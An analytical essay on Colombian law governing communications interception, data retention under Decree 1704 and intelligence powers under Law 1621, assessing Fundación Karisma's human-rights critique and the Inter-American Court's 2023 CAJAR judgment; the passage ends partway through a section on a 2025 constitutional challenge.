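# Fundación Karisma on communications interception and data retention law in Colombia

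## Karisma and the Colombian rules on interception and data retention

Fundación Karisma is a Colombian digital rights organisation that has argued since the mid-2010s that the country's rules on state surveillance of communications fall short of human rights standards. Its main paper on the subject, Castañeda's *Is data retention legitimate in Colombia?*, appeared in English in January 2016. It measures Colombian law against inter-American human rights standards and compares it with the law of Peru, Mexico and Brazil. Karisma also grades internet providers on privacy, free expression and digital security in a series of reports that began in 2015 and includes Botero and Castañeda's *¿Dónde están mis datos?* (2019). It produced a legal survey with Comisión Colombiana de Juristas in May 2015 (Comisión Colombiana de Juristas and Fundación Karisma, 2015) and a submission to the UN Human Rights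 Committee with Privacy International and Dejusticia. Karisma also signed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2022) with Article 19, Privacy International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group. The brief was filed in the CAJAR case, in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Colombia on 18 October 2023. EFF has published two related reports of its own. Rivera and Rodríguez (2015) thank two Karisma members for their contributions to *State Communications Surveillance and the Protection of Fundamental Rights in Colombia*, and Rodriguez and Alimonti (2020) list Castañeda as a collaborator on *The State of Communication Privacy Law in Colombia*.

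### The terms, with one example

A prosecutor investigating an extortion might have a suspect's mobile number and want to record the suspect's calls starting tomorrow, get a list of the calls the suspect made over the past year, and find out where the phone is now.

Recording the calls is interception, which means capturing the content of a communication during its transmission. The list of past calls is metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content, such as numbers, times, duration, device identifiers and location. The phone's present location is also metadata, but collected in real time. Castañeda warns against treating metadata as harmless, because combined records can reveal more than the calls themselves. To confirm whose number it is, the prosecutor may also need subscriber data, the customer details an operator holds, such as identity, billing address and type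 of connection.

Data retention requires operators by law to keep data about all their users for a fixed period, so that authorities can ask for it later. Unlike interception, which starts with a suspect and captures their communications from then on, retention happens automatically before there is any suspect, so no judge weighs the collection itself. Retention matters to the prosecutor because an operator can hand over last year's call list only if it still has one, whether it kept the list for billing or because the law required it.

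### The Constitution and the procedure code

In their 2015 survey, Comisión Colombiana de Juristas and Fundación Karisma called Colombian surveillance legislation scattered and incomplete. The rules for criminal cases alone are spread across the Constitution, the procedure code and a government decree.

Article 15 of the Constitution makes private communications inviolable. The authorities may intercept or record them only with a judicial order, in the cases and with the formalities set by statute. Article 250 allows the Fiscalía (the Attorney General's Office, which directs criminal investigations) to order searches, seizures and interceptions itself, subject to review by a judge within 36 hours afterwards. The reviewing judge is the *juez de control de garantías*, who protects rights during the investigation and does not try the case. In ruling C-014 of 2018, the Constitutional Court treated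 prior judicial control as the general rule and the Article 250 measures as an exception (Corte Constitucional, 2018). The later review covers both the order and how the police carried it out.

Article 235 of the criminal procedure code, Law 906 of 2004, lets a prosecutor order the recording of communications on her own authority. According to the copy that Función Pública, the civil service department, publishes online, the order may cover any network, and its purpose must be to find evidence or to locate a suspect, an accused or a convicted person. The prosecutor must give written reasons. The authorities in charge of the technical operation must begin as soon as they receive the order, and they bear the costs. Nobody may intercept the defence lawyer's communications. An order lasts at most six months. The prosecutor may extend it while the original grounds persist, but a judge must approve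 each extension beforehand.

The power was narrower until 2011. The foreign ministry's annotated edition of the code, Cancillería (2004), prints the older versions beside the current one. An order lasted three months, could be extended by up to three more, and covered only telephone, radiotelephone and similar communications that used the electromagnetic spectrum. Law 1453 of 2011 doubled the term, removed the limit on extensions and allowed interception on every network. The Constitutional Court had already required a judge's prior approval for extensions in ruling C-131 of 2009.

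Under Article 237, the police have 12 hours to write their report, and the prosecutor must appear before the judge within 24 hours of receiving it. The 2018 ruling added the two periods together and set the outer limit at 36 hours after the investigative step ends, even if the police report is late. Missing the deadline triggers the code's rules on excluding evidence. Congress also added a paragraph to Article 235 in 2018 under which the prosecutor goes to the judge when the investigative activity finishes. On their face, these texts allow a first interception order to run for its full six months before any judge reviews it.

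At the hearing, the judge may question the police and the witnesses, and decides immediately whether the procedure was valid. The suspect does not have to be summoned until the Fiscalía brings formal charges. However, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that a suspect who learns of the investigation earlier may ask to attend with a lawyer, and that the judge must agree.

Under Article 236, a prosecutor who has reasonable grounds to infer that a suspect is transmitting or manipulating data over telecommunications networks can order the judicial police (investigators who work under the Fiscalía's direction) to retain, seize or recover the data. The order can extend to devices and servers, which forensic experts then analyse. The police may hold seized equipment only for as long as it takes to capture the data. Review follows the same timetable as for interception. The Spanish text uses the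 word *retención*, which here means holding one suspect's data after the prosecutor has grounds to do so, not obliging operators to store everybody's records in advance.

The rule for records of past calls is less settled. Those calls are over, so there is nothing to intercept, and the records are in the operator's database. Article 244 of the code lets the police compare publicly accessible data freely but requires the prosecutor's authorisation for a search of confidential data about a suspect. *Sentencia C-336/07* (Corte Constitucional, 2007) went further, requiring a judge's prior order to search personal data that an authorised public or private body has collected and organised for lawful purposes. An operator's call records seem to fit that description. If they do, the prosecutor needs a judge's prior order to see whom a suspect has called, but not to start intercepting the suspect's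 calls.

Some sources read the law differently. Necessary and Proportionate's *The State of Communication and Privacy Law in Colombia* (2020), a web summary on the same subject and from the same year as EFF's report, puts metadata under the same rule as interception, with review only afterwards. Castañeda wrote that access to retained data needed no judicial authorisation and was not reviewed afterwards. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2007 ruling, at least for criminal cases.

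The same doubt applies to a phone's present location. The 2020 summary again groups location with interception and adds that a prosecutor's request is enough for real-time tracking. But in a decision published by the judiciary, Rama Judicial, a court faulted the Fiscalía for locating a woman through the data her operator, Movistar, held about her. The court accepted that privacy is not absolute but objected that prosecutors had skipped the procedure in Articles 244 and 246. Article 246 requires a judge's prior authorisation for police measures that affect fundamental rights and that the preceding chapter does not specifically regulate.

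### Decree 1704, article by article

Decree 1704 of 15 August 2012 sets out what operators must do when prosecutors issue the orders that the code allows. The government issued it to implement the article of Law 1453 that had rewritten the interception rule a year earlier. MinTIC's *Decreto 1704 de 2012* (2012), the ICT ministry's annotated copy, gives the text with notes on what is still valid.

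Article 1 defines interception by its purpose, as a public security mechanism for improving the investigation of crimes, whatever its origin or technology. The definition has no technical content and leaves open whether interception covers anything besides the content of communications.

Article 2 imposes the heaviest duty. Every provider of networks or services that does business in Colombia must install, and guarantee at all times, infrastructure with connection and access points for capturing the traffic on its network. The judicial police may use those points once the head of the Fiscalía or a delegate has authorised it. Providers must also answer interception requests promptly, and the ICT ministry may set technical specifications and protocols by general resolution. There is a separate dispute over whether such access points amount to direct access, meaning a connection that works without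 a request to the operator in each case. Under Article 3, the intercepting authority pays to carry the captured traffic from the connection point to its own premises, and the operator must ensure that the transfer is quick and secure.

Under Article 4, "once the legal requirements are met", operators must immediately give the Fiscalía, through the police group assigned to the case, subscriber data "such as" identity, billing address and type of connection. The government relied on that condition when two citizens challenged the decree before the Council of State, the highest administrative court. It argued that the words already brought in the safeguards of the 2007 ruling, according to the copy of the judgment held by MinTIC.

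Article 5 requires operators to supply the specific information in their databases, such as sectors, geographic coordinates and signal power, that helps to locate the devices taking part in a communication, but only where an interception requires it. Where necessary, they must deliver it online or in real time. In the example, the prosecutor can use Article 5 to find the phone only if she is also intercepting it.

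Operators, Fiscalía staff and judicial police must keep what they learn confidential or face criminal and disciplinary investigation (Article 6). Operators that fail in their duties face the penalties in Law 1341 of 2009, the general statute on the ICT sector, on top of any administrative or criminal liability (Article 7). The ICT ministry inspects compliance.

Article 8 of the 2012 decree repeals Ministerio de Comunicaciones' *Decreto 75 de 2006* (2006), which required remote interception capability only of mobile and trunked radio operators, although all operators had to cooperate. Under the 2006 decree, authorities could obtain subscriber data and cell location only in connection with an interception that already had judicial authorisation. The 2012 decree kept that condition for location but removed it for subscriber data. The 2006 decree also required operators to keep subscriber information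 up to date but set no period for storing it, and the 2012 decree introduced the five-year rule.

### The text now in force

In May 2015 the government compiled the decree's first seven articles into Decree 1078 of 2015, the single regulation for the ICT sector. They became articles 2.2.2.6.1 to 2.2.2.6.7. The duties are the same, but there are two complications about who may receive the data.

Article 4 originally named the Fiscalía "or other competent authorities" as recipients of subscriber data. The Council of State suspended the phrase "or other competent authorities" in 2013 and annulled it on 18 February 2016, and the compiled article omits it. Función Pública's *Decreto 1704 de 2012* (2012) still prints the phrase without marking it as annulled, which can mislead readers who look up the original decree.

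The other complication is that the location article in Función Pública's *Decreto 1078 de 2015* (2015) includes the phrase "or other competent authorities", which never appeared in the corresponding article of Decree 1704. The copy cites Article 5 of Decree 1704 as its source, so the phrase may be a compilation or transcription error, and only the official gazette can settle the question. If the words are genuine, bodies other than the Fiscalía could claim location data under wording that the Council of State struck from the neighbouring article.

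### What the five years cover

The retention duty is a single sentence at the end of Article 4, which requires operators to keep "the information of their subscribers" up to date and store it for five years. The sentence does not specify whether the five years run from collection or from the end of the contract.

On its wording, Decree 1704 requires operators to keep subscriber data for five years but does not require them to keep call records or location histories. The retention article is headed "Information on subscribers", and its examples are identity, billing address and type of connection. The words "such as" leave the list open, but every example is information that belongs in a customer file. The decree never mentions call records (who called whom, when and for how long), and its separate article on location sets no storage period. A prosecutor therefore cannot rely on the decree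 to guarantee that last year's call records exist.

Karisma and its partners have often read the decree more broadly. Castañeda reasoned that the five years must apply to any type of data because Colombian law mentions only one period, but acknowledged in the same paper that it is unclear whether operators must record location for later use. Necessary and Proportionate goes further and describes a duty to store subscriber data "and geolocation for at least five years". The decree contains neither the location duty nor the words "at least". In *Data retention in Colombia, one of the longest in the world*, Castañeda makes the more cautious and accurate complaint that the law does not make clear which data operators have to keep. Part of the confusion comes from a second statute, which also sets a five-year period and does mention the history of a subscriber's communications.

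### The separate regime for intelligence agencies

The Intelligence Law, Statutory Law 1621 of 2013, governs intelligence and counterintelligence work outside criminal cases. It followed a scandal at the Departamento Administrativo de Seguridad (DAS), a civilian intelligence agency that had illegally spied on opposition figures, judges and journalists. The government dissolved the DAS in 2011. The Constitutional Court reviewed the bill before it became law and struck out some of its wording in ruling C-540 of 12 July 2012, according to the annotations in Cancillería (2013). Castañeda, drawing on a 2014 decree, lists the agencies under this regime as the National Intelligence Directorate, the Financial Information and Analysis Unit, the intelligence directorate of the police, and the equivalent commands in the army, navy and air force.

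## Karisma's case against compulsory data retention

Castañeda concludes that compulsory data retention in Colombia is illegitimate and that the country should dismantle it. Karisma's library dates Castañeda's paper to 29 January 2016, three weeks before the Council of State ruled on Decree 1704, so the paper does not consider that ruling.

The paper takes its test from a 2013 report by the Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Under that test, a surveillance measure is legitimate only if it meets four conditions:

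1. A law establishes it in clear terms.
2. It pursues a compelling aim.
3. It is necessary for that aim, adequate to achieve it and proportionate.
4. It respects due process and judicial review.

The test applies only if storing data restricts rights before anyone looks at it. Castañeda argues that it does, because combined records reveal so much, and cites a UN special rapporteur in support. A measure is illegitimate if it fails any of the test's four conditions, and he finds that Colombia's data retention fails all of them.

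Congress could answer some of Castañeda's objections by writing a better law that fixes the vague wording, arbitrary retention period and loose rules on access. But he also argues that a blanket order to store data can never meet the standard, because it works automatically and no judge reviews it. Only that objection supports dismantling retention altogether. He leaves the matter slightly open, inviting anyone who thinks retention can respect rights to argue the case publicly.

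### A clear basis in law

Castañeda argues that only the elected legislature can impose a restriction of this kind. The Colombian government imposed the retention duty for criminal cases by decree, whereas Mexico put its whole regime into statutes. He also finds the Colombian rules unclear. They apply to all telecommunications providers, but the data they mention seem to concern only telephony, so it is uncertain whether they cover internet traffic. They also allow access in an investigation of any crime, however minor. Still, he does not treat legality as the main problem, since a legislature can pass a law that violates rights.

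Two citizens, each in his own name, had already challenged the decree in court. In case 2013-00018, Ferney Camacho González challenged the phrase "o demás autoridades competentes" ("or other competent authorities") in Article 4. He argued that it opened customer files to countless unnamed officials, including intelligence officers with no judicial police powers. Luis Gustavo Moreno Rivera challenged the whole decree, and the court joined the two cases.

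According to the judgment of the Consejo de Estado (Council of State), three ministries defended the phrase. The justice ministry said it merely referred to the authorities that carry out interceptions under Article 235 of the procedure code. The defence and ICT ministries said that bodies other than the Fiscalía can also order interceptions, such as the Supreme Court when it investigates people with special legal immunity. All three also relied on the condition in Article 4 that the legal requirements be met first.

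On 18 February 2016 the Council annulled the phrase. It reasoned that under the Constitution only a statute can authorise intrusions into private communications, and that a decree implementing a statute may fill in details but not widen it. Article 52 of Law 1453, the statute behind the decree, gives "the prosecutor" the power to order interceptions. The "competent authorities" in that article are the police who do the technical work, whereas the decree used similar words for additional bodies that could demand the data. The Supreme Court example failed because that court investigates members of Congress under an older procedure code, to which the decree does not apply.

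Two of the five judges dissented, reading the phrase as a harmless reference to other bodies with judicial police functions, such as the tax authority. Two of the three judges in the majority were *conjueces*, substitutes from outside the court.

The Council rejected every other claim and left the five-year storage duty in place. It also rejected Moreno Rivera's argument that the subject required a statutory law, the special type of law Colombia uses to regulate fundamental rights. The Council reasoned that the decree did not regulate the core of any right and only gave operators duties that helped the authorities use powers they already had. The ruling was a clear defeat in domestic law for the position Castañeda had taken three weeks earlier.

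Even so, if a decree may not widen its statute, as the Council held in striking the phrase, some statute must authorise the five-year storage duty. Article 52 of Law 1453 concerns the interception of particular people and does not mention storing customer data. The decree also cites Law 1341 of 2009, which lets the state impose duties on operators for national defence and public security, but those duties concern the provision of services and the use of infrastructure. Neither claimant made this gap a separate ground of challenge. The Council quoted the Inter-American Court's requirement, from a Brazilian wiretapping case, that the law be precise and set clear, detailed rules. One sentence about keeping "the information of their subscribers" falls well short of that, so Castañeda's first premise is sound under the inter-American standard, even though it failed before the Council.

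### A compelling aim

The American Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on rights for a few aims, namely protecting the rights of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Castañeda adds that a state may not broaden these aims at will, and that a threat to public order must be real and verifiable. Colombia limits the use of retained data to criminal investigation and intelligence work but does not specify which threats justify retention. Mexico at least lists threats to national security in a statute.

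The English version of the paper makes this premise unclear by switching between a "legitimate" and a "compelling" aim. The Spanish original, *¿Es legítima la retención de datos en Colombia?*, uses the more demanding word, *imperativo*, in its list of conditions. The distinction matters because solving crimes is plainly a legitimate aim. In its 2007 ruling on database searches, the Corte Constitucional called society's interest in investigating crime a good that the Constitution protects. Castañeda himself quotes a regional official who cited investigating serious crimes as an example of an imperative aim.

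His conclusion that retention lacks a legitimate aim therefore goes too far for criminal cases. He does show that Colombian law does not distinguish between a kidnapping and a petty theft, but this is better understood as a failure of proportionality. His complaint is stronger against the intelligence agencies, whose aims are much vaguer.

### Necessity and proportionality

Castañeda argues that a measure must be more than useful to count as necessary. It must meet an urgent and certain need, go no further than is essential, and operate only in exceptional cases. Retention operates all the time on every customer's data, and he considers this alone enough to rule out necessity.

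Investigators can reasonably reply that nobody can recover past records unless an operator kept them. If the victim in the extortion case reports the threats eight months after they began, a preservation order, which tells an operator to freeze a suspect's existing records, cannot bring back anything the operator has deleted. If the suspect has since cancelled the contract, an old customer file may be the only link between the number and a name. Citing a 2005 article by Patrick Breyer, Castañeda accepts that retention may help to investigate past events but says that it does little to prevent future crimes. That objection is weak because criminal investigation is mostly about past events.

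The main disagreement is over how often investigators need data that operators would otherwise have deleted, and how much those cases matter. Castañeda predicts that a proper assessment would show that retention contributes little compared with targeted techniques, but he cites no such assessment for Colombia, which he blames on the secrecy around retention's use. The lack of evidence weakens the state's case more than his, because the standard he applies requires the state to demonstrate necessity. The state also has a less intrusive tool than it had in 2016, because the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime provides for preservation orders. Colombia adopted the convention through Law 1928 of 2018, according to a legal summary by Global Network Initiative (2022) that Karisma helped to revise.

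To judge proportionality, Castañeda weighs how badly a measure affects rights, how important its aim is, and whether achieving the aim justifies the harm. He admits this is hard to do in the abstract and relies partly on a comparison with other countries. The table gives the position as he described it in early 2016.

| Country | Retention period | Does access need a judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 5 years | No |
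| Peru | 3 years | Yes, for traffic and location data |
| Mexico | 2 years | No, though a new procedure code would require it for location |
| Brazil | 5 years for telephony, 1 year for internet | Yes for internet records, unclear for telephony |

The periods are less comparable than they look because the countries store different data. Mexico's two years cover the numbers involved in each call and its start and end times, while Colombia's five years, on the wording of Decree 1704, cover subscriber data. Keeping records of everybody's calls for two years is arguably a much greater intrusion than keeping names and billing addresses for five. Castañeda has a stronger case when he calls the Colombian period arbitrary, because the decree's recitals do not explain it and the ministries did not defend it before the Council of State.

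Castañeda also relies on two foreign judgments. On 8 April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the EU's data retention directive. Castañeda stresses the court's finding that the directive covered practically the whole European population, with no limit by place, person or type of communication and no link to the seriousness of the crime. He argues that all of this applies to Colombia.

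The other judgment is *Halabi* (29 November 2005), in which an Argentine federal appeals court struck down a law requiring customer details and traffic records to be kept for ten years. The judges found that the law did not make clear what traffic data were, who could see them or in which proceedings, and insisted that access would need a judge's authorisation. They also objected that it put every user under suspicion for ten years. *Halabi* supports Castañeda on vagueness as well as scale, though the Argentine retention period was twice as long as Colombia's and the Argentine law expressly included traffic records.

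### What European law now allows

European law has changed since Castañeda wrote, partly in his favour. In December 2016, the EU court applied the same reasoning to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige*. It held that states may not order the general retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, in October 2020, the court kept that rule but set out what retention states may order. They may order general retention of traffic and location data for a limited time when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, they may order retention targeted at particular groups or places, and general retention of the IP addresses assigned to the source of a connection, again for a limited time. They may also require operators to keep data on the civil identity of all users, even to fight crimes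 that are not serious.

These rulings do not bind Colombia, but they weaken one of Karisma's claims. In his column on the length of Colombia's retention period, Castañeda wrote that the European court had recognised that data retention in itself violates privacy. The court actually treats retention in itself as an interference with privacy, which may be justified depending on the data, the purpose and the limits.

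The strength of Karisma's case depends largely on what data Colombia's five-year retention duty covers. If it covers only subscriber data, as the decree's wording suggests, that data resembles the identity data that European law lets states retain for everyone, and the comparison with *Digital Rights Ireland* is much weaker. If it also covers call records, as Castañeda reads it, the proportionality argument is very strong. The decree would also fail the legality requirement even more clearly, because it would impose a mass archive of call records without ever mentioning calls.

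### Whether access needs a judge

Castañeda claims that no judge controls access to retained data, before or after the fact, in either criminal investigations or intelligence work. Karisma Foundation (2018) repeated part of this claim in a factsheet, which said that interception requires a judge's authorisation but access to metadata does not. The claim is true only for some data. The factsheet is also wrong about interception in criminal cases, which a prosecutor can order before any judge sees the matter.

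The main evidence against the claim is ruling C-336 of 9 May 2007. A citizen, Alejandro Decastro González, had challenged the articles of the procedure code that let prosecutors authorise searches of confidential databases. The Fiscalía argued that looking up a suspect in a database is a kind of search, no more intrusive than searching the suspect's home, so review afterwards is enough. The Constitutional Court disagreed, holding that a database search is not one of the measures that Article 250 exempts from a judge's prior approval, and does not resemble them.

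The court also explained that those measures get lighter treatment because they usually concern facts that may suddenly change or be altered, so investigators have to move quickly. That reason hardly applies to records an operator must keep for five years, so compulsory retention, if anything, strengthens the case for asking a judge first.

The 2007 ruling requires the judge to apply a test close to the one Castañeda found missing. The judge must ask whether the search has a legitimate purpose, whether it is relevant and suitable, and whether a less restrictive method would work as well. The judge must also weigh the seriousness of the crime, and investigators may not request data indiscriminately. Article 244 of the code adds a second review within 36 hours after the search ends. Castañeda was therefore wrong about control both before and after access where confidential records in criminal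 cases are concerned.

Courts have applied the rule to phone records. In a 2022 case published by Rama Judicial, a municipal judge reviewed a search for call records in a database held by the operator Tigo before it went ahead, and a second judge extended the search for 15 days. Investigators have not always complied. In the Movistar location case, also reported by Rama Judicial, the court found that skipping the judge had violated the woman's right to control her data.

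In the 2020 country report, Rodriguez and Alimonti accept the rule on database searches but, like the web summary from the same year, put metadata under the interception rule. They base this on a 2011 resolution of the communications regulator that defines interception to include traffic data. Global Network Initiative also finds no power to request metadata separate from interception. The two rules are compatible if the interception rule covers traffic data captured during a call and the database rule covers records of past calls, though neither source makes that distinction. Either way, a judge is involved at some point, contrary to what Castañeda wrote in 2016.

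His claim is right about storage itself, since no judge decides whether an operator should keep a given customer's data. It is also much stronger when applied to intelligence agencies, which obtain data under a separate statute.

Subscriber data are the hardest case. Rodriguez and Alimonti state that the law requires no judicial authorisation for them in criminal investigations. The government's defence of Article 4, however, implied that the 2007 ruling covers them. The Procuraduría, an independent watchdog that gives opinions in such cases, went further and told the Consejo de Estado that the "legal requirements" in the article include a prior judicial order, which would mean that police need one even to obtain a billing address.

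The 2007 ruling does not settle the point, because a customer's name and address could plausibly be either "private" information, which requires a judge's order, or "semi-private" information, such as a person's dealings with social security bodies, which an administrative authority can order released. Police practice supports Castañeda's account. Under a 2008 resolution described by Necessary and Proportionate, operators must give the police's criminal investigation directorate a username and password to look up subscribers one at a time, which leaves no obvious role for a judge. Within criminal investigations, his claim is therefore most convincing for subscriber data, the only category that Decree 1704 clearly obliges operators to keep.

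## Intelligence powers and who oversees them

Article 44 of the Intelligence Law lets an intelligence agency get a suspect's past call records with a letter from its own director, while a prosecutor probably needs a judge's prior order to get the same records. Karisma and its partners have disputed this power, along with the power in Article 17 to monitor the electromagnetic spectrum, which means scanning radio frequencies.

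Congress passed *Ley 1621 de 2013* to limit intelligence services that, according to EFF (2015), had worked for almost sixty years without comprehensive rules on their functions. The law (Congreso de la República, 2013) lists the purposes that agencies may pursue and allows an operation only if no less harmful activity would achieve them. It also forbids collecting intelligence on people because of their political opinions or their membership of a union or human rights organisation.

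### What the two articles allow

Under Article 17, an agency may monitor the spectrum if it includes the activity in an operation order or work mission. It must destroy anything it collects that does not serve the law's purposes. Under the article, monitoring "does not constitute interception of communications". Intercepting private phone calls or private data communications remains subject to the Constitution and the criminal procedure code, and is allowed only in judicial proceedings. Intelligence agencies therefore have no power of their own to listen to a private call. But the law does not define monitoring, so an officer cannot tell from the text where it ends and interception begins.

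Article 44 concerns data that operators already hold. Where technically feasible, they must give an agency the communication history of telephone subscribers linked to an authorised operation, the technical data that identify those subscribers, and the location of the cells their phones are using. They must also supply any other information that helps to locate the phones. The agency's director or a delegate makes the request in writing, without review by a judge.

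An agency may request records going back no more than five years, but Article 44 does not require operators to store any. If an operator has already deleted last year's call records, the article does not make it liable for not having them.

### The case for monitoring without a judge

The Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) approved Article 17 in ruling C-540 of 2012, describing monitoring as a random and indiscriminate search of the spectrum. Its *Sentencia C-369/25* (2025) recalls that the 2012 ruling contrasted this "impersonal and abstract" activity with a criminal investigation, which starts from a reported crime and looks for the people responsible. On this view, monitoring needs no judicial order because it does not follow any individual.

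Under the 2012 ruling, agencies may not use monitoring to intercept or record private communications, which still requires a judicial order, or as a pretext for violating fundamental rights. But the court accepted that monitoring implies the "incidental capture of communications" that reveal threats to national security.

The government defended the same distinction between monitoring and interception in 2025. The ICT ministry compared monitoring to watching the traffic flow on a motorway, and interception to searching a vehicle and its occupants. It added that officers would have to follow the usual legal procedure if monitoring turned up something that called for interception. The defence ministry said that requiring a judge's approval first would weaken the state's ability to prevent threats. This argument has some merit, because a judge cannot name a target in advance when the purpose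 of a scan is to find out who is transmitting.

The motorway comparison works less well for radio signals, because a receiver that picks up a signal may also pick up its content. In their brief in the CAJAR case, Article 19, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Fundación Karisma, and Privacy International called the court's 2012 reasoning circular, because the court had concluded that monitoring is not interception on the ground that the Constitution would not allow it to be. They quoted an earlier Privacy International paper, according to which only a few techniques, such as heat detection and direction-finding, can avoid interfering with a communication. The UN Human Rights Committee warned in 2016 that monitoring could lead to the interception of private communications without a rigorous assessment of whether it was lawful and necessary.

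The national spectrum agency, which checks that radio users keep to their technical limits, offered the Corte Constitucional a more workable test based on whether a signal is demodulated or decoded. Obtaining the content of a communication requires one or the other, and the agency's own checks do neither. Article 17 could have included this test but does not. The test would still leave metadata unprotected. Escuela de Privacidad, a privacy organisation, told the court that monitoring can track devices without obtaining content, and that officials could then identify the devices' owners by combining the results with other data, using statistical analysis and machine learning.

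This distinction applies to two police systems that Privacy International reported on in 2015. PUMA belonged to the police's criminal investigators, and the Integrated Recording System belonged to the police intelligence directorate. Both took traffic from operators' networks rather than scanning radio frequencies, so Article 17 cannot justify either system. Criminal investigators could still use PUMA lawfully with an order from the Fiscalía. The intelligence directorate has no equivalent power to capture content, and Article 44 only lets it request data about subscribers linked to an operation.

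### Who approves an operation and who checks it

Each agency approves its own operations. Under Articles 14 and 15 of the Congreso de la República text, the director or the head of a unit signs the order after checking that the operation fits the law's purposes and is necessary and proportionate. The more an operation may restrict fundamental rights, the more senior the official who must approve it, but the agency decides who that is. An officer who carries out an operation that violates human rights cannot use following orders as a defense.

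Inspectors from the police or the armed forces report each year to the defence minister on whether the agencies under them have complied. For a civilian agency such as the National Intelligence Directorate (DNI), an inspector reports to the president. These reports are secret, and the agencies may not reveal their sources or methods even to the inspectors.

The only outside body with a standing mandate is a congressional commission of eight members, four from each chamber. Each chamber's group must include at least one member from the opposition parties, unless those parties decline. The commission can summon agency directors, request extra reports from inspectors and propose a motion of censure against a minister. It must report any crimes it learns of to the authorities.

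The commission has far fewer resources than its mandate requires. The law gives it a staff of three: a secretary, an adviser and a transcriber. They and the aides whom members assign to the work must undergo a trust assessment by one of the intelligence agencies at least once a year. The commission has no role in approving operations. It sends its annual report to the president in secret, and Congress debates intelligence matters in closed session.

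Events since 2013 suggest that internal approval has not been enough. *Caso Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados "José Alvear Restrepo"* (2023), the Inter-American Court's official summary of the CAJAR judgment, cites press reports from early 2020 that described army units intercepting communications and keeping computer files on individuals. The Fiscalía later confirmed that two CAJAR lawyers appeared in its investigation as targets of computer-based tracking, but refused to give them copies of the file. If army units did intercept communications for intelligence purposes, either their commanders approved something the law forbids or the units acted without approval.

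The commission is harder to judge. The press revealed the 2020 affair, but the commission may have known of it and kept silent, as its members must. This secrecy protects operations, but it also prevents voters from finding out whether the commission works.

### The 2022 brief

Karisma's broadest criticism of the 2013 Intelligence Law is in a text it signed with Article 19, Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Privacy International. Colombia had told the Inter-American Court that laws passed after the DAS scandal now regulated intelligence properly. The four organisations replied that the 2013 law was itself part of the problem.

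The organisations began with the purposes for which agencies may act, which include the "security and defense of the Nation" and the protection of its economic interests. The law does not explain what counts as a threat to either. The organisations acknowledged that the European Court of Human Rights accepts "national security" as a precise enough ground, but asked the Inter-American Court to be stricter because Colombian officials had so often treated human rights defenders as enemies. The facts of the case support their argument. The judgment's summary records that in 2003 the then president gave a speech about people who served terrorism while hiding behind "the banner of human rights". The law's ban on targeting people for belonging to a human rights organisation offers some protection, but an official who sincerely regards a lawyer as a guerrilla ally can still claim to be responding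 to a threat.

The organisations and the state agreed that the law does not allow intelligence agencies to intercept communications. The organisations said that agencies had nevertheless intercepted CAJAR's communications after 2013, violating the requirement that any interference have a legal basis. Colombia could answer that breaking a law does not make the law defective. The organisations argued, however, that the agencies' monitoring power was undefined, involved no judge and had little oversight, which made the abuse easy to commit and hard to detect.

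Karisma's argument on metadata is its strongest. In a 2009 case against Brazil, the Inter-American Court held that privacy protects the origin, destination, time and duration of calls as well as their content. Article 44 lets an intelligence agency obtain this metadata without a judge's approval. That is difficult to defend because, under Colombian law, a prosecutor investigating a known crime faces more control than an intelligence officer pursuing a suspicion. The officer also does not have to give the operator any reasons, and the law does not require the approving official to record who the target is or how long the surveillance will last.

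The brief is less reliable on retention, where it reads Decree 1704 as broadly as Castañeda did and treats Article 44 as part of the same storage duty. The organisations' points about the agencies' own files are better supported. The law creates committees to remove data that agencies should not hold, but sets no deadline for deleting the rest. It also keeps intelligence documents secret for up to 30 years, which the president may extend by another 15.

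The organisations complained that human rights defenders had no real way to correct or erase the information agencies held about them, and asked the court to require the state to notify people it had monitored.

### What the Inter-American Court decided

In its 2023 judgment, the Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos found that the army, police and DAS collected information on CAJAR's members from the 1990s until at least 2005 with no clear, public statute to authorise it. A DAS unit called G3 followed the lawyers, intercepted their phones and emails, and compiled psychological profiles of some targets. The court found that the surveillance was politically motivated and aimed to discredit CAJAR and neutralise its work. State agencies also passed personal information about the victims to paramilitary groups. The court found that intelligence activities against CAJAR continued after the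 2013 law took effect.

The court largely agreed with the four organisations on judicial control. It held that a judge must authorise any measure to intercept, monitor or track communications and set its method, duration and scope. According to EFF's analysis, the court applied the same rule when agencies ask private companies for personal data, specifically including location data, IP addresses, cell tower data and the metadata of emails and messaging apps. Article 44 does not meet that standard as it stands, because it lets agencies obtain cell locations and call histories with only a director's signature.

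The court also recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning control over one's personal data. People may ask what data an intelligence agency holds about them, where the data came from and why the agency keeps it. They may also have it corrected or, in justified cases, deleted. The state can restrict access for security reasons, but only under specific and strict rules. It may not classify a document merely because an intelligence agency holds it, though Article 33 of the Intelligence Law comes close to doing that.

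The court ordered Colombia to rewrite its intelligence rules. The new rules must state:

- the legitimate purposes of intelligence work,
- the kinds of people and activities that agencies may target,
- how much suspicion they need,
- how long surveillance may last.

Agencies must keep records of every step, including logs of who opened electronic files, and report periodically to oversight bodies. A judge must approve surveillance of communications in advance, except in emergencies.

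EFF welcomed the ruling but regretted that the court had not clearly separated targeted from mass surveillance and condemned the latter, as the brief had asked. The passage on judicial control, as the 2025 Colombian ruling quotes it, refers to surveillance techniques whether "selective or large-scale". So the court did consider mass surveillance, but required a judge's approval for it instead of banning it. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a judge who must define a measure's scope and assess its proportionality would struggle to approve an open-ended scan of everyone's communications.

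### The 2025 challenge and Karisma's change of position

Six citizens tried to enforce the judgment through the Constitutional Court. They argued that it had superseded the 2012 ruling, so the court should strike down parts of Articles 17 and 33 or require a judge's approval for monitoring. The defence ministry replied that the Inter-American Court had examined events from before the 2013 law, and that Colombia had since fixed the problem. But the judgment found that surveillance continued under that law, which contradicts the ministry's reply.

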